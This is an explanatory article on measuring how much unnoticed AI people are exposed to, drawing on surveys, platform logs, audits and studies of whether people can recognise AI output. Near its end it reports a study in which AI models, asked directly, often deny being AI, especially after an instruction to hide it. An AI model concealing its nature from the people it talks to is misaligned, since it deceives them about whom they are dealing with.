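# Measuring how much AI a population is exposed to when people cannot tell

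## AI that people do not notice, and the four ways it is counted

Exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is contact between a person and the output or decision of an AI system, even if the person did not choose or notice it. Governments want to know how exposed their populations are, and they usually find out by asking people whether they use AI. This question works well for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people have to open and type into, but badly for AI that companies run inside services people use for other reasons.

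An invented example shows the difficulty. Joan is 58 and works in a warehouse office. At breakfast she scrolls through a social media app, where a ranking program has chosen which of several hundred new posts she sees, and in what order. She searches for how long a sprained ankle takes to heal and reads the paragraph at the top of the results page, which a language model (a program that generates text) wrote a second earlier. At lunch she comments on a video about a local planning row, and a filter removes the comment within a minute. She writes to a delivery company about a late parcel and gets a courteous reply that is signed "Customer Care" but was written by software. In the evening she applies for a better job. Software scores the applications, and the recruiter reads the thirty with the highest scores, which do not include Joan's.

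An interviewer then calls Joan and asks whether she uses AI. She says she doesn't, which is true as she understands the term, because she has never opened a chatbot. But she has been exposed to five AI systems since she got up.

Many real people are in a position like Joan's. In February 2026, 51 percent of US adults said they do not use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). In the same survey, described at length in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Since at most 49 percent of adults use chatbots, at least 11 percent must read AI summaries without using chatbots. People most often named chatbots as the technology that first comes to mind when they think of AI, which may partly explain why someone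 who reads summaries can answer as Joan did.

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) write in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* that "not using AI" does not mean "not exposed to AI". They call exposure *personal* when it comes through tools that a person deliberately uses, and *ambient* when it comes through AI that others run around that person. Joan's exposure that day was all ambient, and she missed it, as many people do. Jones (2025), in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, reported a Gallup survey which found that nearly all Americans use products containing AI every week and that 64 percent do not realise it.

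### What the unnoticed systems do

A recommender is a program that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. It starts with a pool of posts or videos and estimates how likely the person is to click, watch, reply to or share each one, based on what they and other users did with earlier items. It then sorts the pool by those estimates and shows the top of the list. Platforms define relevance differently, but R Street Institute (2025) describes engagement data and user behaviour as the common ingredients. According to *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, recommenders probably shape people's online experience more than any other type of AI.

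Joan sees only posts that people wrote under their own names. The program just set their order, and to notice that, she would need to see the feed she would have had without the program.

Moderation systems look for material that breaks a platform's rules or the law. Typically, a model learns patterns from items the platform has already removed, scores each new item by how closely it resembles them, and either acts on a high score or passes the item to a human reviewer. YouTube says, in an account published by Singapore's media regulator IMDA, that its machine learning finds such material "even before it is viewed". Google initially reported removing about 228 million YouTube comments in the first three months of 2019, and automated systems first flagged 99.3 percent of them, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

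Moderation mostly removes things, so the people who would have read Joan's comment have no way of knowing it is gone. Joan may notice, but she cannot tell whether a person or a program took it down, and YouTube uses both. Platforms can also leave a comment up but show it to fewer people, which its author may not notice. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, counts this "demotion" as content moderation in the text that the Council of the EU published.

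An embedded assistant is a language model that a company builds into a product people already used, such as a search engine, a mail program or a complaints desk. The model takes what the person typed, often adds documents that the company has looked up, and writes a reply that appears where the product's ordinary output used to be. Joan did not ask for a summary when she searched, and she could not have switched summaries off beforehand. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature that users cannot turn off, though after searching they can pick a filter that leaves only web links. The delivery company's reply is harder to recognise as AI, because a polite paragraph about a parcel reads much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

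The software that scored Joan's application is one of a group of systems that sort people for an institution. Parikh and colleagues give the examples of an insurance claim and the waiting time in an emergency department. In each case the person receives a result, but the institution may never say how it reached that result.

### Four sources of evidence

**Self-report** is what people say in surveys about their own use of AI or contact with it. Statistical offices, polling organisations and universities collect it, and governments often pay for it. For example, the UK's science and technology ministry supported the survey of everyday AI use by Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*. The unit is one person's answer, and the denominator (the group a percentage is taken from) is usually all adults in a country, so a good sample has the advantage of including people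 who use no AI. The main weakness is that people cannot report AI they do not notice. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, based on answers from 1,163 US adults, includes a warning that some respondents may not know they are using AI in certain applications.

**Usage records** are the logs that a company keeps of activity on its own service. The company chooses what to log, so the raw unit may be an account, a conversation or a removed comment. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *What Google's new AI study tells us* that Google used 15 million conversations to study what people do with its AI tools. Logs include people who don't notice the AI, so Joan's search for sprained ankles could well have made her one of the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI summaries that Google reports in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. But the denominator is the service's own users or conversations,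 so someone who never visits is not counted, and one person with two accounts can count twice. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects this way to studying smoking with data from cigarette purchasers only.

In an **audit**, researchers, journalists or regulators test a system from outside by giving it controlled inputs and recording what it returns. They might run the same two hundred searches every week, or open a sock puppet account (one that imitates a user, often automatically) and save whatever the feed displays. The raw unit is a displayed item, such as a post, a results page or a label, and the denominator is everything displayed during the test. An audit can therefore detect AI that users overlook and companies do not disclose, but it cannot by itself show how many people saw the same thing. Under the Digital Services Act, an "independent audit" is instead a yearly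 check, paid for by the platform, on whether the platform has met its legal duties.

**Adoption statistics** give the share of organisations or workers that say they use AI. Official statistical agencies collect most of the careful ones, and consultancies publish their own. The unit is normally a firm, with one employee answering for it, and the choice of denominator changes the result a great deal. Brookings cites a study of 850,000 US firms in which fewer than 6 percent used AI-related technologies, but the average was 18 percent when the researchers weighted each firm by its number of employees, because large firms were likelier to use AI. Brookings also compares a Census Bureau figure of about 9 percent of firms with one of 72 percent from the consultancy McKinsey, whose sample contained too many large corporations to represent firms in general. The employer that screened Joan's application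 adds one "yes" to such a count, however many applicants it screened that year.

### Prevalence and its denominator

The quantity that governments are after is a prevalence, which is the share of a defined group that has some characteristic at a given time or during a given period. For exposure to AI it is:

prevalence = people in the group with at least one contact in the period ÷ all people in the group

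None of the four sources directly gives both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction for ambient exposure. Suppose an audit finds an AI summary on 30 of every 100 searches, and that summaries appear at random. Someone who makes ten searches a month then has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ chance, or about 97 percent, of encountering at least one that month. Exposure is therefore 30 percent of searches but about 97 percent of people who search that often.

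Three American surveys each produced a figure of 57 percent, but they measured different things, so the figures don't confirm each other. In Brookings' survey of June 2025, 57 percent of adults said they used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools, but it relies on a Census Bureau survey from the same month that asked each adult about the whole household. If only one partner in a couple uses AI, both would answer yes to the Bureau and only one to Brookings. In an earlier Pew survey, 57 percent of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a week, although only 33 percent had ever used a chatbot.

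### Sampling error and measurement error

Sampling error arises because a survey reaches only some people, so by chance the sample will include a few too many or too few AI users. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* answers yes, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That is about 1.3 percentage points either way for Pew's 5,119 adults at a share of 60 percent, and about 2.8 points for Brookings' 1,163 adults at 57 percent. Weighting the answers to match the population typically makes the true margins somewhat wider, but a larger sample narrows them.

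Measurement error arises when the instrument records the wrong thing, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If 90 of every 100 adults in a town encountered AI last week and 40 of them recognised it, a survey of 500 adults would put exposure near 40 percent. A survey of every adult would put it at exactly 40 percent, with no sampling error, and would still be 50 points too low.

Published margins of error leave out this second kind of error, though it is often the larger. When Pew asked about search summaries, 60 percent of adults said they had read one and another 10 percent were not sure. If all of the unsure group had read one, the share would be 70 percent, a difference several times the sampling margin. That difference does not account for people who were sure but wrong.

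Company records have the same problem. Platforms also use the word "prevalence", meaning roughly how much of what people see breaks a given rule, and they estimate it by having reviewers label samples of content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes the rise to improvements in its reviewers' training and workflows, which changed how they labelled the samples. Counts that do not rely on samples can be wrong too. Google later revised its 2019 count of removed YouTube comments because its reporting system had missed some of the removals.

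### Where the count enters policy

Counting how many people are exposed to AI can help governments decide whom to protect. Gottfried and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, so a ministry that planned from chatbot surveys would give older people low priority, even though their insurance claims may go through an automated system. People who limit their own use of AI may also still be exposed to it. In a survey of 2,055 UK adults for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42 percent said they deliberately limit their use, while 70 percent thought that avoiding exposure would be difficult or impossible. Company logs may not show how many children are exposed, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to protect them but does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to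 find out which users are minors.

Regulators also need to know when a service is large enough for stricter rules. The threshold under the same Act is an average of 45 million monthly "active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Anyone exposed to what a platform displays is an active recipient, so Joan's scrolling would count if she lived there, whatever she told the interviewer. Platforms publish their own figures at least every six months, and the European Commission may also use other information. In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT would still be over the threshold if that number were three times too high. Roblox, a gaming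 platform that joined the tier at the same time, reported roughly 48 million, so its true number would be below the threshold if the count were 7 percent too high.

Governments also use the count to judge whether a programme is working, and the choice of source can reverse their conclusion. Suppose Joan takes a publicly funded course on AI skills and learns that AI wrote the paragraph about her ankle. When the interviewer rings again a year later, she says she has used AI. The survey now shows AI use going up, while the company's logs show her making the same searches as before.

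## What counts as being exposed to AI

Joan truthfully told the interviewer what she uses, but readers of the survey will probably take her answer to mean what she is exposed to. Five separate terms help avoid this confusion: use, contact, exposure, awareness and effect.

### Use, contact, exposure, awareness and effect

A person *uses* an AI system by deliberately operating it, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. A *contact* is a single event in which an AI system's output or decision reaches a person, such as a summary appearing on their screen or a filter deleting their comment. *Exposure* is a person's contacts over a period, taken together, so anyone with at least one contact in March was exposed in March. *Awareness* is recognizing that AI was involved, and an *effect* is any change a contact causes in what the person knows, does or receives.

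The term "exposure" comes from exposure science, which studies people's contact with pollutants and other agents. *Adoption of an official ISEA glossary* (Zartarian, Bahadori and McKone, 2004) gives the definition that the field's international society voted to adopt, which describes exposure as "contact between an agent and a target". This definition does not require choice, awareness or harm. A family breathing carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler is exposed, even though they did not choose to breathe the gas and cannot smell it. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's wording, which the trade magazine ISHN summarises in *All about exposure assessments according to the EPA*, agents can also be social or psychological, and can do good as well as harm.

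Most of the five can occur without the others. A shop owner who switches on a chatbot to answer customers and never reads its replies uses AI without being exposed to it, while the customers are exposed without using it. Joan's ankle summary told her to rest, which she was doing anyway, so that contact had no effect. The recruitment software also affected her husband, who had hoped to work fewer hours once she got the better job, although it never handled anything of his. Only exposure and contact always occur together, because exposure consists of contacts.

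Awareness is the hardest of the five to separate from the rest in a survey. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) tests survey designs on simulated respondents. One example asks how often people think they encountered AI-made content in the past 30 days. Someone who knows a lot about AI may answer "often" because they are good at spotting it, while someone who knows little may answer "rarely" after seeing the same posts. The improved wording asks about content that respondents *believed* was AI-made, which is a better question but no longer measures exposure. Respondents can also overreport. If Joan's neighbour decides that a chatbot wrote a stiff letter from the council when a clerk did, the neighbour will report a contact that never happened.

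In the February 2026 Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 66 percent of US adults say they interact with AI at least several times a week, while 51 percent do not use chatbots. At least 17 percent must therefore be in both groups. These people have noticed AI other than chatbots and count encountering it as "interacting", but the question does not measure how much AI they failed to notice. Noticing AI is also different from having heard of it, which Pew reports as awareness. 96 percent of adults have now heard of AI.

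When someone scrolls past an AI summary, it is unclear whether that counts as a contact. Media researchers have argued about the same problem for decades, since a television can be on in an empty room. *Measuring Exposure and Attention to Media and Communication* (Neijens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) separates the opportunity to see something, which requires only open eyes in front of it, from attention, which is the mental effort a person gives it. For AI, it makes sense to count any opportunity to see as a contact, because company logs and audits record what a system displayed but not whether anyone read it. A survey that asks who *read* a summary uses a stricter definition, so it will give a lower figure even if everyone answers accurately.

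### What the borrowing from air pollution changes

Parikh and colleagues take their distinction between ambient and personal exposure from research on air pollution, where the ambient level is the concentration of a pollutant in shared air and personal exposure is what one individual breathes in. *What Are the Net Benefits of Reducing the Ozone Standard* cites studies that found personal ozone concentrations up to 90 percent below ambient ones.

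In air research, both terms describe the same pollutant at two points on its way from the source to the lungs, and a person's exposure does not depend on choice. Parikh and colleagues instead sort exposure by whether people choose it. This is useful because regulation can reach what institutions run and education can reach what people choose, but it loses the distinction between the level in the environment and a person's own exposure, which air researchers need. *Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology* lists the gap between one person's exposure and the average person's, and the gap between that average and the ambient level, as separate sources of error. An audit, the closest equivalent AI has to a monitoring station, measures a level in the environment. Whatever level it finds, Joan's own exposure to summaries is zero in any week when she doesn't search.

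Within personal exposure, Parikh and colleagues propose five dimensions to measure:

- access, meaning devices, connection and skill
- tool portfolio, meaning which systems a person uses and through which channels
- intensity, meaning how often and how long, and whether that is changing
- purpose, such as work, health or company
- dependency, meaning how far the person relies on the tool.

They draw on the survey that Brookings used to show why several dimensions are needed. In it, 73 percent of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never use AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. The purposes of use follow a different pattern. Among Black adults, 30 percent use AI for health, compared with 16 percent of White and 9 percent of Hispanic adults, though some of these groups are small. For institutions, they add the regulatory environment, the platform's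 rules on things like data retention and safety filters, and properties of the model such as its training data and how often it is updated.

The five individual dimensions fit Joan's day badly. Recruitment software scored her, but she was not using it for any purpose and does not depend on it. The institutional dimensions describe that software better, but none of them measures how often it makes decisions about people like her, which a government would want to know.

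One problem Parikh and colleagues raise with their own framework is that the two kinds of exposure overlap. A person who scrolls through health posts has chosen to scroll but has not chosen the ranking. Similarly, the same paragraph would have counted as personal exposure for Joan if she had searched because she wanted the AI summary. Because of this overlap, adding the two shares would count some people twice. Pew's shares for chatbot use (up to 49 percent) and for reading AI summaries (60 percent) add up to as much as 109 percent. The share who do at least one of the two lies somewhere between 60 and 100 percent, and finding it requires asking the same people both questions.

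They also point out that one person's use can change what other people see, because platforms build feeds from collective behaviour. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from X, where the chatbot Grok answers users' questions in public threads. Someone who asks Grok about a vaccine post has personal exposure, while everyone who later reads the answer as they scroll past has ambient exposure, because they didn't ask for it. This complicates studies that compare users with non-users, because non-users' exposure rises as more people use the tool.

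### Reach and dose

*Reach* is simply the prevalence of exposure, and *dose* is how much contact each person had in the period. Suppose two towns have 1,000 adults each, and in both towns 900 adults saw at least one AI summary last week. Reach is 90 percent in both. In Ashby each of the 900 saw two summaries, and in Birley each saw 40:

Ashby: 900 × 2 = 1,800 contacts

Birley: 900 × 40 = 36,000 contacts

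Birley's dose is twenty times Ashby's, and a survey that asks "have you seen one?" would find the towns identical.

Advertisers have long dealt with this by calculating gross rating points, which Neijens and colleagues explain are the percentage of the target group that a campaign reached multiplied by the average number of contacts per person reached. Ashby scores 90 × 2 = 180 points and Birley 90 × 40 = 3,600. But the same total can come from very different patterns. If 800 people in Birley saw one summary each and the other 100 saw 352 each, the town would still have 36,000 contacts and an average of 40, but most people there would have seen fewer summaries than anyone reached in Ashby.

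The pattern matters because, as Parikh and colleagues warn, the response may not keep moving in one direction as the dose grows. Moderate contact might help people while extreme contact harms them. If so, Birley could be better off than Ashby if its contacts were spread evenly and worse off if they were spread unevenly, even with the same average in both cases. Nobody yet knows how the response changes with dose, so an estimate of dose should describe how contacts are spread as well as their mean.

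Contacts also differ in importance. Joan's morning scroll gave her several hundred ranked posts and her job application gave her a single decision, but the decision mattered far more to her. A combined total would hide that difference. Doses therefore make sense only within one kind of contact, such as summaries seen or applications scored. Exposure scientists use "dose" more strictly, for the amount of an agent that gets inside the body. The equivalent for AI would be what a person takes in, which a count of displayed items does not measure.

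### Five hard cases

Definitions of exposure to AI differ in which systems they count as AI and which contacts with those systems they count as exposure. A broad definition counts any contact with a system that works out its outputs from data or encoded knowledge. A narrow one counts only people who knowingly operate something they would call AI. The narrow definition is closer to ordinary speech. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), every participant called Microsoft's Copilot a clear example of AI, but they generally thought of social media algorithms as something else.

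| Case | Whom a broad definition counts | Whom a narrow definition counts |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter or comment moderator | The sender, and everyone who reads what is left | Nobody |
| A human-written article that a ranking program chose | Every reader | Nobody |
| An email that a colleague drafted with AI | The colleague and the recipient | The colleague |
| A doctor who follows a triage score | The doctor and the patient | The doctor, if she knows the score is AI |
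| A weather app | Everyone who checks it, if AI helped make the forecast | Nobody, unless they sought out an AI forecast |

There is little doubt that a spam filter can be AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to explain the EU's AI Act, give the example of a filter that learns from emails people have labelled. It is less clear whether a filter exposes people to AI, because the messages it blocks never reach them. But every email in a person's inbox is there because the filter let it through, and the same goes for each comment left up under a moderated video. By this standard, almost everyone with an email address is exposed, which is true but not very useful. The number of genuine messages the filter hid from each person would be a better measure.

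The ranked article is an example of what DeVerna and colleagues call AI-curated content, which an algorithm selected or ordered, as distinct from AI-generated content, which a model wrote or drew. Both are contacts under a broad definition, but they should be counted separately. A government considering labels for synthetic text needs to know how much generated material people see, while one worried about what feeds promote needs to know how much curated material they see, most of which may have been written by people.

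Whether the colleague's email counts as exposure depends on how much the AI contributed. Most people would count a message written entirely by a model, but nobody would count one in which it only corrected a comma. The AI Act contains a possible cut-off. *Article 50*, on the European Commission's website, exempts AI companies from a duty concerning their systems' outputs if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what it received. A researcher could use this cut-off but would struggle to apply it, because the recipient sees only the finished email and the sender may not remember which sentences came from the model.

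The patient in the triage case experiences the wait but never sees the score. If the doctor sees the score and overrules it, only she has been exposed, so a count of exposed patients needs the share of scores that doctors follow. The score may also be too simple to count as AI under the law. Many risk scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method that turns a weighted sum of factors, such as age and pulse, into a probability. The Commission's guidelines put some systems based on such methods outside the legal definition of AI, but the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression remains inside the Act when it helps decide matters such as who is eligible for public benefits. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Council's approach is better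 for counting exposure, because the patient waits just as long whichever method produced the score. A list of the decisions that software makes about people would therefore serve better than a list of techniques.

The weather app is the weakest case for a broad definition. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *What is an AI system?*, the Commission does not count traditional physics models as AI, even when machine learning speeds them up. Two people could therefore see identical forecasts on different apps, with only one of them counted as exposed to AI, and neither would have any reason to care. Weather apps were nevertheless among the products counted in the finding that 99 percent of Americans use AI every week, as Axios reported in *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025).

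### The dispute over broad and narrow definitions

The objection to a broad definition is that it counts almost everyone as exposed. If the share is already 99 percent, it cannot show that old people are more exposed than young ones, that exposure doubled last year, or that a new law reduced it. Such a definition also tends to keep growing. *The Digital Exposome* (Petit and Vuillerme, 2026) bases its concept on exposure "rather than mere usage", and includes both interactions with digital technology and proximity to it. Its list of population-wide exposures includes algorithmic curation, blue light and electromagnetic fields. That breadth may suit a study of lifelong health, but a ministry could do little with the total.

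A narrow definition is practical because people can answer questions about it. They generally know whether they opened a chatbot, and the answers differ between groups and change over time. But this definition leaves out the AI that people cannot refuse. Even if Joan had never used a chatbot, software would still have scored her application. The narrow figure also doesn't rise when companies add AI to existing products, because nobody has to do anything new to be exposed. The law already treats people as exposed even when they operate nothing. Article 50 requires organisations that run emotion-recognition systems to inform "the natural persons exposed thereto", whom a narrow definition would not count. The EU's count of active recipients also includes people who are only exposed.

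Everyone breathes some ozone, so its reach is 100 percent, but ozone exposure is still informative because researchers measure how much people breathe. They can treat AI exposure the same way. The objection that nearly everyone is exposed to AI applies only to reporting reach alone. In Birley, a broad definition counts both the 800 light users of summaries and the 100 heavy ones as exposed, and the dose distinguishes them. The narrow figure remains as one part of the total, called personal exposure.

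The drawback of a broad definition is that dose is harder to measure than reach. Joan might be able to say whether she has ever seen an AI summary, but she could not say how many she saw last month or count the posts that a program left out of her feed. A broad definition therefore helps only if the counts come from a source other than Joan's own reports.

### Exposure as economists use the word

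Economists who study AI and jobs also write about "exposure", and they mean something else. In occupational exposure, the question is how much of a job AI *could* do or speed up. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, follow the usual test, under which a task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They say plainly that this measures neither adoption nor job losses. A job's score is the sum, over its tasks, of:

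share of working time × credit for the task

A task gets a credit of 1 if a general-purpose AI system could by itself halve the time it takes, and 0 if AI could not halve it. Researchers usually give a credit of ½ to tasks where AI would need additional software or the ability to interpret images to do this. If a worker spends 40 percent of their time on full-credit tasks, 40 percent on half-credit tasks and 20 percent on tasks with no credit, the job scores 0.4 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.6. The score would be 0.4 if the half-credit tasks earned nothing and 0.8 if they earned full credit.

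The credit given for software that does not exist yet greatly affects the number of exposed workers when researchers count those in jobs that score above 0.5. Using the standard set of ratings, which GPT-4 produced in 2023, Mouchel and colleagues count 5.5 million exposed workers in the United States at zero credit, 36.2 million at a credit of ½, and 74.1 million at full credit. Researchers cannot determine the right credit from data, because it depends on how much weight software that does not exist yet should get today.

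Those millions need not have encountered an AI system. A paralegal whose firm bans AI still has one of the most exposed jobs in the version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match real usage, with a score of 0.86. A warehouse picker who follows routes set by software all day would probably score low because AI cannot lift the boxes, despite having a great many contacts with AI. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) scores websites from 0 to 5 by how many of their typical activities ChatGPT could perform or assist with. Most social media and entertainment sites score 0 or 1, even though people like Joan encounter ranking programs there hundreds of times a day.

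## Why people fail to recognise AI

Joan did not notice any of the five AI systems that reached her, and the reasons differed. Nothing on her screen showed that a program had arranged her feed. She saw the delivery company's reply but thought a person had written it. She saw the paragraph about her ankle and followed its advice, but thought it was just part of the search engine.

Survey writers need to separate these causes because better questions fix only some of them. Asking about "the summary at the top of the search results" can help Joan remember the ankle paragraph, but no wording can get her to report a post that was left out of her feed.

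### Nothing shows that AI is there

In 2015 many Facebook users did not know that a program chose what they saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, nearly all of whom opened the site every day. To avoid revealing that the feed was filtered, the researchers asked each person to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five were sure it would.

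These 25 participants instead thought they had missed posts by scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. When the researchers showed them all their friends' posts alongside the ones Facebook had displayed, some discovered that friends they thought had gone quiet were posting regularly. One woman had taken a friend's apparent silence to mean that they weren't close.

People who knew about the program behind Facebook's feed opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 times for those who did not. They had not been members for longer and did not have more friends. All seven people who ran a page or group knew about the program, apparently because Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reached.

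Forty people from one area cannot show what share of all users were unaware, and awareness has probably spread since then. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) believed that feeds rely mainly on engagement. But people who know that a program ranks their feed still can't tell from that which posts it moved. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) finds that a post's rank strongly influences what users do even when they are unaware of the ranking. A well-informed user can therefore correctly report being exposed to AI without knowing how much.

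Moderation is harder to detect than ranking because readers of a moderated comment thread have nothing to compare it with. Most of the people who had worked out that Facebook filtered their feed did so by comparing how much they saw from different friends.

### People take AI output for human work

People can see or hear generated text, images and voices, so in principle they could recognise them. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested whether they can. Accuracy was mostly close to 50 percent, the score expected from guessing when half the items are AI. Only eight of the 34 estimates were clearly better than guessing: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

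Some of the studies were too small to detect modest skill. Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of judges, and seven of the 30 studies had eight or fewer. With eight judges, an accuracy of 75 percent has an uncertainty range of about 41 to 93 percent, so it counts as no better than guessing. Larger studies would probably find some ability, but not much, since average accuracy across the studies of application statements and academic writing was 58 percent.

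Accuracy in everyday life is probably lower, because these tests ask people to look for AI. In one experiment in the review, with only 21 women, participants who knew in advance that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who did not know.

People who are looking for AI also mistake real content for it. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants began by calling 63 percent of the images fake, and became less suspicious after a few more. Still, of the 15,205 people who judged at least ten images, 34 percent got at least nine of the first ten right. Outside an experiment, though, people rarely find out whether they were right. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that they become overconfident because they remember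 the fakes they caught and never notice the ones that fooled them.

Conversation gives people more chances to detect a machine, but it may not be enough. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a smaller test in Finnish, where the language and culture were expected to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

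AI was still easier to recognise in live speech in early 2026, when none of the nine systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human in spoken dialogue. AI voices are harder to recognise in recordings. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners identified AI voices as AI only about 60 percent of the time. About 80 percent of the time, they thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person.

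*REALITYTEST* (2026), by researchers including staff of the UK's science ministry, asked 503 UK adults if they had ever been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 63 percent (315 people) recalled a case, though an appendix gives the number as 301. Nine in ten of the cases involved customer service.

The 63 percent figure does not measure exposure, because it leaves out everyone who talked to an AI without suspecting it and includes people who suspected a human of being one. One online discussion that the researchers collected is about call-centre workers who are tired of callers mistaking them for machines.

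Asking the other party whether it is an AI is not reliable either. In one study, researchers gave 784 people imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31 percent of the replies were direct questions. When the researchers put those questions to AI models, the models admitted to being AI in 8 to 92 percent of written replies, depending on the model. After a single instruction to hide it, of the kind a company could add, even the best models admitted it less than 30 percent of the time.

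### People see the system but do not call it AI

A late 2024 survey of 3,975 US adults by Gallup and Telescope is the source of the finding that nearly all Americans use AI products and 64 percent do not realise it. Jones, who covered the survey for the news site Semafor, explains that respondents said whether they had used AI-enabled products in the past week and, separately, which products they had used. Gallup (2025) reports that 36 percent said they had used an AI-enabled product, and the 64 percent is the remainder. It also reports that 99 percent had used at least one of six products that Gallup counts as AI-enabled: navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media.

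Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* reverses this result, giving 64 percent as the share who *did* report using products with AI. Brookings has the direction right but describes the 36 percent as people who realise that "these products" use AI, when they had answered a general question about their own week. Someone who knows that Siri uses AI but never talks to it could answer no without being mistaken about any product.

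The 99 percent figure is also easy to misread. Respondents reported using products such as maps or streaming services, and Gallup assumed, without observing it, that these products contain AI. This assumption is safe for a social media feed but less so for a weather app whose forecast may come from a physics model. A shorter product list could have given a lower figure for the same behaviour, and the survey's 2.6-point margin of error does not account for the choice of products.

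Gallup got a very different number with the wording of a later survey. In *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, only 65 percent of adults reported using personalised content at least weekly, with film and product recommendations given as examples. The share would probably have been much closer to 99 percent if people had counted every ranked feed and shopping page.

Ellyn Maese, a Gallup researcher, told Axios that people are confused about "what is just a computer program versus what is truly AI". For many, true AI seems to mean a chatbot. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, the most common answers were chatbots (29 percent) and robots and science fiction (8 percent). Only 3 percent named search engines, 2 percent social media and 1 percent customer service assistants, although Joan encountered most of her AI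 in these.

In the same survey, 36 percent of adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day. Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 79 percent of AI experts believed Americans interact with AI that often, at a time when 27 percent of adults said they did. The experts were guessing too, but they were probably counting systems that the public was not.

Changes in what "AI" means to people can also distort trends. The share of Americans who thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more fell from 28 percent in December 2022 to 22 percent in February 2024. They are unlikely to have encountered less AI by then. More likely, ChatGPT, which had only just come out at the time of the earlier survey, had narrowed the word to something few people yet used daily. In 2026, Pew stopped giving recognising speech and pictures as examples of AI in its question on how much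 people had heard about it. This may have affected answers to the questions that followed, so the new wording could explain part of the rise in that share from 31 percent in 2025 to 36 percent in 2026.

It is hard to explain to survey respondents what "AI" means. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK that tested draft questions for a poll in more than 140 countries. Participants generally thought of chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as the word for AI in general. A definition based on tasks that "usually require human thinking" confused people more than it helped.

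Gallup settled on a definition that names specific tools and uses, such as writing text and creating images. People will understand it better, but their answers will mostly be about generative AI, so the poll will provide little information about ambient exposure.

### Who recognises less

Older people probably recognise AI less often. Gottfried and colleagues found that 61 percent of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 36 percent of those aged 65 and over. That is only indirect evidence, but a study of 104 adults in Ramos's review found that the odds of identifying AI-generated images fell with age.

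The evidence on education is weaker. The image study found no significant effect of education, although people with higher incomes, who tend to be more educated, were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. How often people go online may matter more. An earlier Pew study, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, found that regular internet users were more likely to be aware of AI in their lives. The Facebook users who knew about ranking were also the ones who opened the site most.

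These differences can create gaps between groups that don't exist. Suppose that a town has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older adults, and that 900 of each were exposed to AI last week. If 80 percent of the exposed younger adults noticed, but only 40 percent of the older ones, a survey would find:

Younger: 900 × 0.8 = 720, or 72 percent

Older: 900 × 0.4 = 360, or 36 percent

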